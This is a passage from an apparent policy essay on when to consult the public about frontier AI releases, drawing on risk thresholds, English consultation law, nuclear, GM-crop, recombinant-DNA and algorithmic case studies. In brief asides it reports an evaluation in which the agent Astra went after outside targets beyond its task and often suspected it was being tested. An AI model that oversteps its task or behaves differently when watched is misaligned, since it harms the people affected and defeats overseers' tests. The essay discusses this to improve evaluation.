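The initial 5% is an estimate of a fact, but the test does not provide it, and specialists who rely on earlier models and their own judgement may disagree widely about it. If the initial estimate is 20% instead, a clean result leaves a risk of about 5.3%, and even the person with the 2% threshold would withhold the model. A disagreement about facts can therefore look like a disagreement about values. Asking the public only "should the company release this model?" cannot show which kind of disagreement it is. It would be more informative to ask people how much harm they would risk for a given benefit, and to leave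 the initial estimate to people who have studied the models.

### Who should set the threshold

In some industries a regulator sets the acceptable level of risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

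California and New York have written only half of such a threshold into their AI laws. According to Anterola and colleagues, the laws define a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the size of the harm but puts no number on its likelihood.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies state how much risk is too much and use that to help choose capability thresholds. They want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. But they call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to ultimately define risk thresholds. They discuss three grounds for choosing the level of a risk threshold.

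- Revealed preferences are the risks people already seem to accept in daily life, for example by driving. This is a weak guide to AI, because drivers choose the risk and get the benefit, while the victims of a cyberattack on a water company do neither.
- Thresholds from other industries have a track record, but regulators in aviation and nuclear power can estimate risks much more reliably than anyone can for AI.
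- Cost-benefit analysis is essentially the calculation with B and H. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

Anterola and colleagues criticise companies' thresholds for being ad hoc and having limited justification, and try to translate them into a common minimum that any company may exceed. The numbers in their cyber model are their own illustrative estimates, and they found too little evidence to propose a minimum for biological risks.

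Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) provides the best evidence on what experts want. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 specialists, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
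| AI companies now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Raman and colleagues also recommend deliberation among several kinds of stakeholders. The experts agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, which is consistent with their distrust of companies.

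Respondents were less keen on input from the general public, which scored 0.66, the lowest of six sources, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions and 1.04 for the people most affected. Some doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge to contribute. This is a fair worry about capability thresholds, but much less convincing about risk thresholds, which set how much harm to accept. The question about public input covered thresholds in general, so the 0.66 may combine quite different opinions about the two types.

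Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation with 45 participants. Its questions covered topics such as computing power and how to measure systems against a threshold, and participants most often recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues as a source. The participants evidently already followed the subject, so the consultation shows little about what the wider public would accept.

Stelling and colleagues base half of a company's score for how it defines its risk tolerance on whether it holds public consultations or seeks guidance from regulators. At least one company scored zero because they found no evidence that it had done either. A company that consulted only regulators could presumably still earn the marks.

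## Evaluating first and consulting afterwards

The most familiar way to involve the public is to ask for comments after the experts have finished. A company or agency defines a problem, has its experts assess it, and publishes a finding or draft decision. Anyone can comment before a deadline, and the organization then weighs the comments and decides. For a frontier model, this would mean publishing the test results with a provisional release decision and holding back the release until people had responded.

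By the time the public is consulted, the evaluators have already chosen which harms to test for and how much evidence is enough. This order therefore works best when few people would object to those choices.

### Why experts might go first

People can answer a concrete question more easily than an abstract one. When the British government consulted on new nuclear power stations in 2007, many people said they would support them only if the government dealt with concerns such as radioactive waste and the risk of taxpayers paying for cost overruns (Department for Business, Enterprise & Regulatory Reform, *Meeting the Energy Challenge*, 2008). Such conditions are useful to a government, but people can set them only if they know roughly what the problems are.

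Experts who go first can also remove false alarms. In the earlier worked example, a test raised an alarm for 135 of 1,000 models, but only 40 of those had the dangerous capability. Suppose evaluators give the 135 models a second test that has the same error rates but fails for unrelated reasons. It would raise an alarm for 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms would be real, compared with 30% after the first test. If the public heard only about confirmed alarms, people would spend much less time worrying about harmless models. But the second test would also wrongly clear 8 dangerous models, and nobody outside the evaluation would know that the first test had raised an alarm about them. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing the alarms they dismissed and why.

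Finally, experts can direct attention to options that work. For example, AISI's simulation showed that a more explicit ban on internet access almost stopped Astra from going after outside targets. Their advice helps less if they considered only a narrow range of options, because they can't test a safeguard that nobody has suggested to them.

### What English law requires

English courts have had to decide when a public authority consults too early or too late. Thornton and Edwards, in *Power hungry*, set out the four requirements the courts apply, which lawyers call the Gunning principles after a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent:

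1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for its proposals that people can consider them intelligently and respond.
3. It must give people adequate time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it finalises the proposals.

Under the first principle, an authority must consult before it has made up its mind, and under the second, only once it has a proposal and the evidence for it. The third principle requires it to allow a reasonable time for the consultation. So an authority may carry out the technical evaluation before it consults, as long as it hasn't yet made its decision.

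These rules apply to public authorities, not to companies like OpenAI, but they are a useful test of the Astra release. A consultation based on the August notice would have failed the second principle because the notice had no scores. One that began with the September 1 announcement would have come too late to meet the first. OpenAI could have made time for a suitable consultation by publishing the results alongside its proposed restrictions, then waiting for comments before it decided.

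According to Thornton and Edwards, the courts allow an authority to commission expert reports during a consultation without disclosing all of them. But if the authority learns something new that could be significant to the decision, fairness may require it to let people respond. In *Edwards v Environment Agency* (2006), the agency had relied on undisclosed reports about air emissions. The reports were highly specialised and novel, and outsiders could not have known that they existed.

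### Greenpeace and the nuclear consultation

The best-known case about consulting before the evidence is ready is *R (Greenpeace) v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, which the High Court decided in February 2007. The case arose from a promise the British government made in 2003, when it concluded that new nuclear power stations were economically unattractive and that it still had to resolve important issues about nuclear waste. It did not rule out building them one day, but it promised "the fullest public consultation" and a further White Paper before any decision to do so.

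In January 2006 the government reopened the subject. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Our Energy Challenge* (2006) invited views on medium- and long-term energy policy in general, and people had 12 weeks to reply. BBC News' *At-a-glance* (2006) lists the main questions, which covered how to cut carbon emissions and how to keep energy supplies reliable as Britain imported more gas. On nuclear power, the department said the option was still open and asked whether there were particular considerations to take into account. It did not propose to support new nuclear power stations.

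The document contained no substantial information on cost and waste, the two issues that had held the government back in 2003. Almost all of that information emerged after the consultation closed. The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which was advising the government, published its draft report two weeks after the deadline, according to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007). In July 2006 the government announced that it supported new nuclear power stations, without having asked the public to comment on the new material.

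Greenpeace, which had complained about the process in April 2006, took the government to court. The judge, Mr Justice Sullivan, agreed that the consultation was unfair. He thought the document looked like an "issues paper", which gathers opinions before anyone has made a proposal, and that the 12 weeks added to the impression that this was only an early stage. He asked how it could be fair to tell people that a committee was studying one of two major obstacles, and then to decide without inviting comments on the committee's conclusions.

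The judge also found the information on waste seriously misleading. *Judicial Review of the Consultation on the Energy Review* (Blowers, 2007), a draft by a member of the waste committee, explains that the committee's recommendations covered only waste that already existed or that existing commitments made unavoidable. Britain had to do something with this waste, so choosing the least bad option could be ethically acceptable. Waste from new power stations was different, because the government could avoid creating it. Blowers worried that people would take the committee's advice as a solution for both kinds, and that this would weaken public support for its plans for the existing waste. Even excellent work by the committee could have misled the public if officials used it to answer a question the committee hadn't considered.

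The ruling was against the consultation process rather than nuclear power itself. Sullivan said a consultation is unlawful only if something has gone "clearly and radically wrong", not just because the authority could have run it better. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, he declared the process unlawful but did not grant the order Greenpeace wanted, which would have quashed the decision.

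The government decided not to appeal. Alistair Darling, the responsible minister, said he would consult again although there was "a race against time" with climate change, according to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* (2007). The head of the Nuclear Industry Association warned that the ruling might delay action on climate change and energy security.

The second consultation ran from May to October 2007. This time the government stated its preliminary view that energy companies should be allowed to invest in new nuclear power stations, and published its evidence on 11 issues, including cost and waste. Greenpeace had demanded information on both in *Nuclear consultation* (2007), as well as on the effect on renewable energy and the risk of terrorist attacks. The government ran a separate consultation on waste disposal, timed so that people could read both documents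 before responding to either.

The government received about 2,700 written responses, and nearly 1,000 people attended one-day workshops in nine towns and cities. It selected the workshop participants to match the population and asked for their views after they had heard the main arguments. Some environmental groups withdrew from the process. In January 2008 the government confirmed its preliminary view. It also said it would strengthen the nuclear inspectorate and require operators to set aside money for decommissioning.

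The second attempt satisfied the second Gunning principle much better than the first attempt did. It is harder to say whether the proposals were still formative, because ministers had announced the same policy in July 2006. The outcome is consistent both with strong evidence for nuclear power and with ministers having already made up their minds. It is also unclear how much the public influenced the conditions, since the government had proposed a package of supporting measures before it consulted. The government said it would give more weight to evidence and arguments than to the number of people for or against, which is reasonable for a consultation but makes the consultation's influence difficult to measure from outside.

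The case partly shows the risk of consulting too early. The 2006 document would have been fine as a first round, with another to follow once the evidence on cost and waste was available. But the government treated the first round as the last, and then took 18 months to get from its original decision to one it could defend in court. British officials later used several rounds for mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that uses a second woman's egg.

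### Recombinant DNA and the city of Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research began in the early 1970s, when scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that the resulting organisms might escape and cause harm. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, for a programme to evaluate the hazards, procedures to stop the molecules from spreading, and guidelines for researchers. They also called for an international meeting of the scientists involved, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. The NIH released its guidelines on June 23, 1976.

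This process was cautious and fairly open by the standards of the time, but scientists had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety. People living near the laboratories had little part in the process.

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research before an overflowing audience. Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory in the city, and Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that a local newspaper had published an exposé. At a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, P3 and P4. It also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

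The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he chose the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists. Scientists were themselves divided over the hazards, so he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also worried about leaving control of the experiments to people with an interest in doing them.

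Sullivan instead chose Cambridge residents from different backgrounds, including a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, and a businessman who was a former mayor. The chair of Sullivan's board was the city's health commissioner and another member was an infectious disease doctor, so it wasn't purely a lay panel, though people often describe it as one. It also wasn't a mini-public, because Sullivan picked the members himself rather than drawing lots.

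The board had to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants, request laboratory designs, and ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could safely go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

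The city made practical additions. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge required biohazard committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and workers to have specific safety training. Technicians handle the material every day, and a board that included a nurse might well think of them, but the sources used here don't record who suggested it. The council adopted almost all of the recommendations unanimously in February, about seven months after it voted for a three-month moratorium.

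George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Citizens remained involved after the verdict. By December 1977 a new citizens' committee was overseeing the research, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the old board advising it.

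This order failed in Cambridge in that the experts' guidelines did not settle the matter for the people who would live with the risk, and the city stopped the work. But the evaluation itself did not fail, because the board ended up agreeing with most of it. The board's success is some evidence for evaluating first, since its members had finished guidelines to examine and improve. They also had months to work, advice from outside the laboratories, and a moratorium that kept the universities from going ahead in the meantime. Few people who respond to a public consultation have any of these.

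The board could only say whether the experiments were safe for Cambridge, though, not whether scientists should be combining genes from different species at all. And a city can supervise a laboratory within its borders much more easily than it can supervise an AI model that people use all over the world.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union also evaluates genetically modified crops before consulting the public on whether to approve them. A company applies, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses whether the crop is safe. The authority publishes its opinion, and the public can comment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it.

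Member states have repeatedly failed to agree on whether to approve a crop, often after experts had found it safe. Approval and rejection both need a qualified majority, meaning enough countries representing enough of the EU's population. When governments reach neither, the decision goes back to the Commission, which can approve the crop without majority support. This satisfies almost nobody, because opponents see the EU approving crops over their objections and companies get an approval that many governments do not support.

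This was partly because safety was only one of the things people disagreed about. Some governments also cared about the effects on traditional and organic farming, consumers' freedom to avoid modified food, or the power of seed companies. Repeated favourable safety opinions could not resolve these objections. The EU eventually allowed member states to ban the cultivation of approved crops on their own territory for reasons such as land use or social and economic effects, even if they agreed with the safety assessment.

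The order of events does not explain all of this. Some governments also disputed the science, and others may have voted against crops because their own public disliked them. An earlier debate might have produced the same split, and Britain's attempt at one, GM Nation?, did not end the argument. But experts could at least have learned from an earlier debate that a safety assessment alone was unlikely to be enough.

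### Allegheny County's screening tool

A similar problem arises in a recent dispute over the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an AI system that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When somebody calls the county's child welfare hotline to report possible maltreatment, the tool calculates a risk score for the family from data the county already holds. Staff use the score to help decide whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation).

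The county can reasonably argue that it acted responsibly. It chose the developers through competitive procurement, paid for an outside ethical review, and had evaluators examine both the process and the effects. It says community engagement was a priority throughout and that it held six meetings about the project, three of them early on. At community meetings, presenters explained that the tool would not collect new data about families.

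The ethical reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, supported the tool. They thought it would be hard to argue against using the most accurate instrument available, and that not using it raised significant ethical problems. Their argument is serious because the county has to respond to calls with or without the tool, and if staff judge them less accurately without it, they may leave some children in danger and investigate other families needlessly.

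Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the county nevertheless missed the most important objection. They analysed 22 documents on three public AI deployments, including eight documents on the Allegheny tool, to see whose views they recorded and how. The county's "external stakeholders" were people and organisations such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows that the families whose data the tool uses took part.

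In 2019, other researchers who had worked with affected families reported objections that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered this objection, even to reject it. In their view, the county had excluded the objection before participation began. It had asked for bids for "decision support tools" in 2014, and after that the main questions were how accurate the tool was and what data it used, so people who thought the county should not score families at all had no obvious place to say so.

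The later evaluations were similar in scope, measuring accuracy and the gap between the rates at which the county screened in reports about Black and white children. An independent analysis from 2022 found a 20% gap for the algorithm alone, which staff reduced to 9% by using their own judgement. These figures are useful, but a family could accept both and still object to the county treating poverty as evidence against them.

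Pandey and Saxena have good evidence of what the county wrote down, but they did not interview officials or participants, so somebody may have raised the objection at a meeting without anyone recording it. The advocacy groups may have spoken for families to some extent. The 2019 research came three years after the launch, so it can't show that the county knew about the objection and ignored it. Still, the county could probably have discovered the objection by asking the families before it requested bids.

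An authority can also hear such objections later, if it is willing to drop the proposal. Pandey and Saxena describe a law in Oakland, California, under which the city council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a citizens' Privacy Advisory Commission. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are protected. People can therefore object to the purchase itself, not only to its details.

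It has not worked perfectly. The commission's nine members were volunteers without full-time staff. They could recommend against a technology, but they relied on the departments they were supposed to check for much of the information they needed to judge it. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

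## Consulting first and evaluating afterwards

Consulting the public first means asking people to discuss a technology before anyone knows much about its effects. The usual argument for doing so anyway is based on the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can avoid a technology's harms only if it knows about them and can still change the technology, and that both are rarely true at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

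Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer technologies that people can correct later. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, mention inflexibility, long lead times and large scale as features that make a technology hard to control. By that standard, the case for consulting the public early is stronger for an open-weight AI model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released, than for one that runs only on its developer's servers.

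### The case for going upstream

*See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004) made an influential case for consulting the public earlier. Wilsdon and Willis wrote the pamphlet for Demos, a London think tank, after a decade of British rows over mad cow disease, genetically modified (GM) crops and mobile phones.

In Wilsdon and Willis's account, scientists first responded to public mistrust by trying to educate people. A 1985 report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, told scientists that promoting public understanding was part of their job. This approach, which critics call the "deficit model", assumed that people objected because they did not know the facts. After a House of Lords report in 2000 found a new mood for dialogue, officials and scientists turned to focus groups and citizens' juries. Wilsdon and Willis thought this was progress, but complained that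 the link between these discussions and scientists' choices was still unclear, and that organisers tended to ask only particular questions at particular stages.

They wanted to move the discussion "upstream", to a point where it could still affect which technologies scientists develop and why. They thought people should be able to ask who owns a technology, who benefits from it and what it is for, as well as how risky it is. Wilsdon later added blunter questions, such as why scientists should develop one technology rather than another, and who will take responsibility if things go wrong.

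People can discuss most of these questions without test results, but evaluators can't do much with the answers. If a citizens' jury decides that a different kind of organisation should own frontier models, it needs to tell legislators or investors, because testing a model can't change who owns it.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon give three reasons for involving the public: it is democratic, it can make decisions more legitimate, and it can make them better. The third reason most clearly supports consulting first. A late consultation can be democratic if people have real power, and it can win trust if officials listen. But if experts define the problem without asking the public, they may leave out an important concern, and all their later work will leave it out too.

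Demos seems to have become less sure. The think tank's follow-up report was much more uncertain in tone than *See-through Science*, according to the Soft Machines blog post *Uncertainties about public engagement*.

### From public concerns to tests

When consultation comes first, the public helps decide what the tests are for. The organisers describe what the technology might do and what they don't know about it. Participants say what they would want it for, which harms worry them and on what conditions they would accept it. Somebody then has to turn these answers into testable requirements, which may be the hardest step because people seldom state their worries in measurable terms. The evaluators test the technology against the requirements and report which ones it met, which it failed and which they could not test.

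Suppose a citizens' jury says that an AI agent may work for a water company only if it almost never acts outside its task. The evaluators ask what "almost never" means, and the jury settles on less than 1 run in 1,000. If the agent's true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators want a test that an agent right at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

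(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 3,000 runs without a single violation. If the jury had chosen 1 in 100, about 300 would have been enough. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra about 500 runs in each version of its simulation, enough to check the looser limit but not the stricter one. Evaluators who know the jury's limit in advance can plan enough runs.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it would at the water company, which is doubtful for a model that often suspects it is being tested, as Astra did.

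### Nanotechnology in Britain

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was the test case for upstream engagement in Britain. The government feared that people would reject it as they had rejected GM food, and asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the health, safety, environmental, ethical and social questions it might raise. The two academies published their report in July 2004, after a year's work.

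They considered most nanotechnology still upstream because governments and companies had yet to make many of the big funding decisions, its more radical effects were hypothetical, and the public had barely heard of it. Frontier AI as a whole no longer fits this description because companies have already built the data centres and voters have opinions about the pace of development. A use of AI that nobody has built yet may still fit it well.

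The inquiry's working group of 15 included an ethicist, an environmentalist, a social scientist and a member of the National Consumer Council, alongside scientists and engineers. It took evidence from industry, regulators and campaigners. It also commissioned a survey and two workshops to find out what ordinary people thought. At the workshops, organisers presented scenarios and a scientist answered questions.

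The two methods produced different results. In the survey, people who had heard of nanotechnology and could define it were fairly positive. Workshop participants were enthusiastic about the benefits but worried about long-term risks and who would control the technology. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon see good reason to give the workshops more weight, because participants had a chance to discuss the subject. The difference is still a problem for anyone who wants to consult early, because when people know almost nothing about a subject, their answers may depend heavily on how organisers ask.

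The academies made 21 recommendations, including a properly funded public dialogue and ethics training for researchers. In early 2005 the government agreed to support dialogue, though its response never used the word "upstream". A citizens' jury called NanoJury UK met that summer and published its recommendations in September.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 scientists, campaigners, officials and academics between August 2004 and January 2005 to find out how people had received the inquiry. Some had expected the government to use the inquiry to bury the subject, but became more hopeful when they saw who was in the working group. Most of the early sceptics thought the final report had avoided a narrow view of the issues.

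The interviewees disagreed about what early dialogue was for. Some wanted the public to influence the direction of research. Others saw a chance for scientists to "get in first", before alarming stories took hold. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon doubt that one exercise can do both. They warn that officials could start to blame objections on a lack of early engagement, just as they used to blame them on ignorance. One campaigner said that holding a dialogue means listening and changing as a result, and saw no evidence that anyone in charge intended to do so.

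This is useful evidence about how insiders saw the inquiry, although Pidgeon was in its working group. It doesn't show whether the public's worries about long-term risks changed what anybody tested. The interviews ended within about six months of the report, probably too soon to tell.

### A wildfire app that did not exist yet

A recent study in California documented much more clearly how public concerns became technical requirements. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) consulted residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed AI wildfire app before anyone had trained a model for it. The Palisades and Eaton fires had destroyed more than 16,000 structures in the area in January 2025. The smartphone app would combine residents' photographs of the outside of their homes with satellite, weather and other data to score each property's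 wildfire risk and suggest ways to reduce it.

The researchers collected data from December 2025 to mid-March 2026. The app was then only a set of ideas and drawings, including eight sample screens. One of these showed an invented score of 72 out of 100, give or take 10 points. Seven residents attended a 90-minute online town hall, where presentations alternated with discussion and parts of a survey. Another 23 people watched a recording of the presentations and then answered the same survey.

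Two-thirds of the 30 participants said they would be likely to use the app. Privacy was the most common worry, chosen by 18 of the 28 people who answered that question. Only one person doubted that the app's advice would reduce risk, but 19 of 29 said cost might stop them from following it. Hosseini and colleagues grouped the findings under nine values, such as privacy and fairness across neighbourhoods, and wrote design requirements for each. The last column below lists ways an evaluator could check some of these requirements.

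| What residents told the researchers | Requirement for the app | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The app might sell their information to insurers | Share nothing with third parties without separate consent | Track where the app sends photographs and scores |
| They did not know what "72/100" meant | Show a colour, a number and a label, and mark the causes on the photograph | Ask users to explain their own score |
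| Wind, vacant lots and neighbours' plants also matter | Explain which conditions the score includes, and test the app in varied neighbourhoods before calling it fair | Compare its errors across neighbourhoods |
| Cost and property rules might prevent them from acting | State the cost and permissions for each suggestion, with cheap ones first | Check whether renters receive advice they can follow |

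An accuracy test designed by engineers might well have missed that even a perfectly accurate score can be of little use to renters, who aren't allowed to replace the roof.

The study is small, though, and its participants were volunteers who received a $20 gift card. Three lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, the other two communities that had inspired the project. Only five had ever evacuated because of a wildfire or had property damaged by one. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves and have not yet tested them in a working app, so nobody knows whether they are practical or whether the developers will follow them.

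Some of the requirements also involved value judgements by the researchers. A few residents hoped the app would help them keep their insurance, while others feared that insurers would use it against them. Hosseini and colleagues decided that the app should have no connection to insurers by default but should let residents export their own records. This seems a sensible compromise, but the residents didn't choose it, and the researchers could have gone back and asked them.

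### What people can judge in advance

People consulted this early are judging an abstraction. In the wildfire study, 76.7% rated the app as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, although there was no app or model whose fairness anyone could measure. That figure is almost no evidence about the eventual product. The residents' list of what a fair score should take into account is much more useful, because they know about the vacant lots and the eucalyptus trees. Organisers can avoid much of the problem by asking people what conditions a product should meet instead of asking them to judge it.

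Deciding which possibilities people should discuss is harder. One vision of nanotechnology involved tiny machines that could assemble almost anything, which a scientist on the British inquiry dismissed as "purely science fiction". Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon ask whether a public dialogue should spend time on such ideas. Organisers who leave them out are deciding in advance which futures are realistic, but including them may mean that people spend the day on something that never happens. Organisers of a consultation on AI would face the same choice, because experts disagree about what future models will do. It would probably be best to present that disagreement openly.

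Organisers also influence the discussion through the questions they ask. The wildfire researchers asked what was missing from the app and how likely people were to use it. Somebody who thought the money should go to clearing brush instead had no obvious place to say so, like the families in Allegheny County who objected to risk scores altogether. Even a citizens' jury that picks its own witnesses needs somebody to describe the subject at the start.

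Late consultation also has this problem, and it is usually worse because the organisers are by then asking about a finished product. Organisers who consult early can at least let members of the public help write the questions and can include the option of not going ahead. They may choose not to, which is a good reason to have somebody other than the developer run the consultation.

A British official interviewed about nanotechnology worried that the media would cover an early public dialogue in an alarmist way. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon think a dialogue is unlikely to cause a scare by itself. Past research suggests that public fear of a technology usually comes from several causes together, such as accidents, scientific disputes and heavy media coverage.

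The more serious worry is that early opinions may not last. MORI's *GM Food* reports that 56% of people in Britain opposed GM food in February 2003, 46% in June, and 36% in a survey from July to September. Support stayed at 13% or 14%, and most of the shift was towards having no view either way. A government rule based on the February figure would no longer have matched public opinion by the autumn.

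This is a good argument against treating an early consultation as final, but some answers are likely to last longer than others. Someone who doesn't want insurers to see photographs of their home will probably still object when the app is ready, whereas their guess at how useful the app will be may change the first time they try it. Organisers can record people's reasons along with their conclusions, and ask again if the facts behind those reasons change. Experiments can also test whether people who form an opinion early become less willing to change it.

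### GM Nation?

Britain's national debate on GM crops, GM Nation?, had a plan for combining early public input with expert evidence. The evidence came too late.

The government had started farm-scale trials in 1998 to see how GM crops that tolerate weedkillers would affect farmland wildlife. Campaigners tried to destroy some of the crops. According to The Ecologist's *Debate, What Debate?*, the industry had voluntarily agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the results were known. In September 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which advised the government, called for a public debate. It said the trials should not be the only basis for the decision and that the public should evaluate their results.

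The government agreed in 2002. The Royal Society's *GM Science Review* (2003) describes three strands: the public debate, a review of the science, and a study of costs and benefits by the government's Strategy Unit. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, give its terms of reference in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). The organisers were to find out what questions the public had, provide evidence that addressed them, and then let people debate and reach their own informed judgements.

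The first step went roughly as planned. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for people not already active on the issue, to learn how the public thought about GM crops before designing the main debate.

The middle step ran late. The Royal Society was still sending comments to the science review on May 8, 2003, less than four weeks before the debate opened on June 3. On June 4, Baroness Miller of Chilthorne Domer asked in the House of Lords what evidence the public would have about the environmental impact of GM crops (Hansard, 2003). Lord Whitty, the minister, pointed to the information packs and the website. The farm-scale trials were measuring part of that impact, but their results were not yet public.

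The debate lasted until July 18. About 1,000 people attended six large meetings, and local organisations held hundreds of smaller ones. The contractors estimated that 20,000 people took part in the meetings. The organisers received 36,553 questionnaires in all. About 17,000 had arrived by July 11, according to a minister's answer in Hansard, so roughly half or more arrived in the last week.

In November 2003 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called the GM public debate "an opportunity missed". Its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), acknowledged that the debate was innovative and had some modest success, but found that it had not properly informed the wider public or gathered their opinions. The committee complained that the economic review, the science review and the trial results came out "late in the process or afterwards", as quoted in *Government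 face GM debate criticism* (2003), a news report reposted by GMWatch. It also said that the debate had failed to reach people beyond a self-selecting group with existing views. It mainly blamed the government, for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline".

### Late evidence and self-selected participants

The committee's two complaints concern different problems. Participants were less informed than they could have been because evidence came late, and less like the rest of the population because they had selected themselves. As a control, the organisers had recruited 77 people to reflect the population and divided them into ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members kept diaries of what they learned in between. The evaluators also commissioned MORI to survey a representative sample after the debate.

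| Group | How people came to take part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate | They chose to | Just over half wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances |
| Control groups, 77 people | Organisers recruited them to reflect the population | They opposed early commercial growing, but preferred a delay to abandoning GM crops |
| MORI survey, 1,363 people | Interviewers selected a representative sample | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

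The debate's "just over half" and the survey's 36% measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a measure of bias. The debate figure is about growing GM crops under any circumstances, and the survey figure is about GM food. Someone could happily eat imported GM soya and still not want GM crops in a nearby field. Rowe and colleagues had a fairer comparison, because MORI also asked people the same attitude questions as the debate's questionnaire. They found that debate participants were more negative than the public. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* quotes the evaluators' conclusion that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested.

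The control groups help separate the effect of self-selection from the effect of missing evidence. Their members had not volunteered because they cared about GM crops, but they faced much the same gaps in the evidence as everyone else. They were less certain than participants in the open debate and more willing to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Self-selection probably explains most of this difference.

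The control groups' preference for delay looks more like an effect of timing, since "not yet" is a reasonable answer when the main trials have not reported. But timing may not fully explain it. Over the two weeks, members became more convinced of some medical benefits and also more worried about the risks, especially long-term effects on health. The farm-scale trials measured effects on wildlife, so their results would not have settled the worry about health. The groups also had only 77 people, too few to tell how common these views were in the country.

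In the survey, 81% agreed that the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, but only 45% wanted to be consulted personally. This also suggests self-selection, because the people who take part in an open debate are mostly those who want to be consulted and find the time.

Each problem needed its own solution. If the government had published the trial results first and then held the same open meetings, participants would have been better informed, but people who already cared about the issue would still have been overrepresented. If it had drawn participants by lot but kept the June date, it would have learned what a typical group of people thought before the main evidence was available. The industry's promise to wait for the trials suggests the government had some room to postpone the debate, though it was also preparing for a new EU approval process. Three years later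 it made a similar timing mistake with nuclear power, and Greenpeace took it to court.

Neither change would have guaranteed that the debate influenced policy. Rowe and colleagues found that the government later set its policy on other grounds, with no clear input from the debate's results. Participants had suspected at the time that this would happen. The debate's steering board had wanted a report that "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government", but there was no agreed way for the report to affect the decision on GM crops.

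## How views change when evidence comes before or after discussion

GM Nation? had several faults, so it can't show how the late evidence alone affected people's opinions. Experiments can isolate such effects better, by giving randomly chosen groups different information, or the same information at different times, and comparing their views afterwards. Only a few studies are relevant to the order of evidence and discussion. The main ones concern nanotechnology, GM food and a road in Australia, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on frontier AI.

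### Early opinions and later facts

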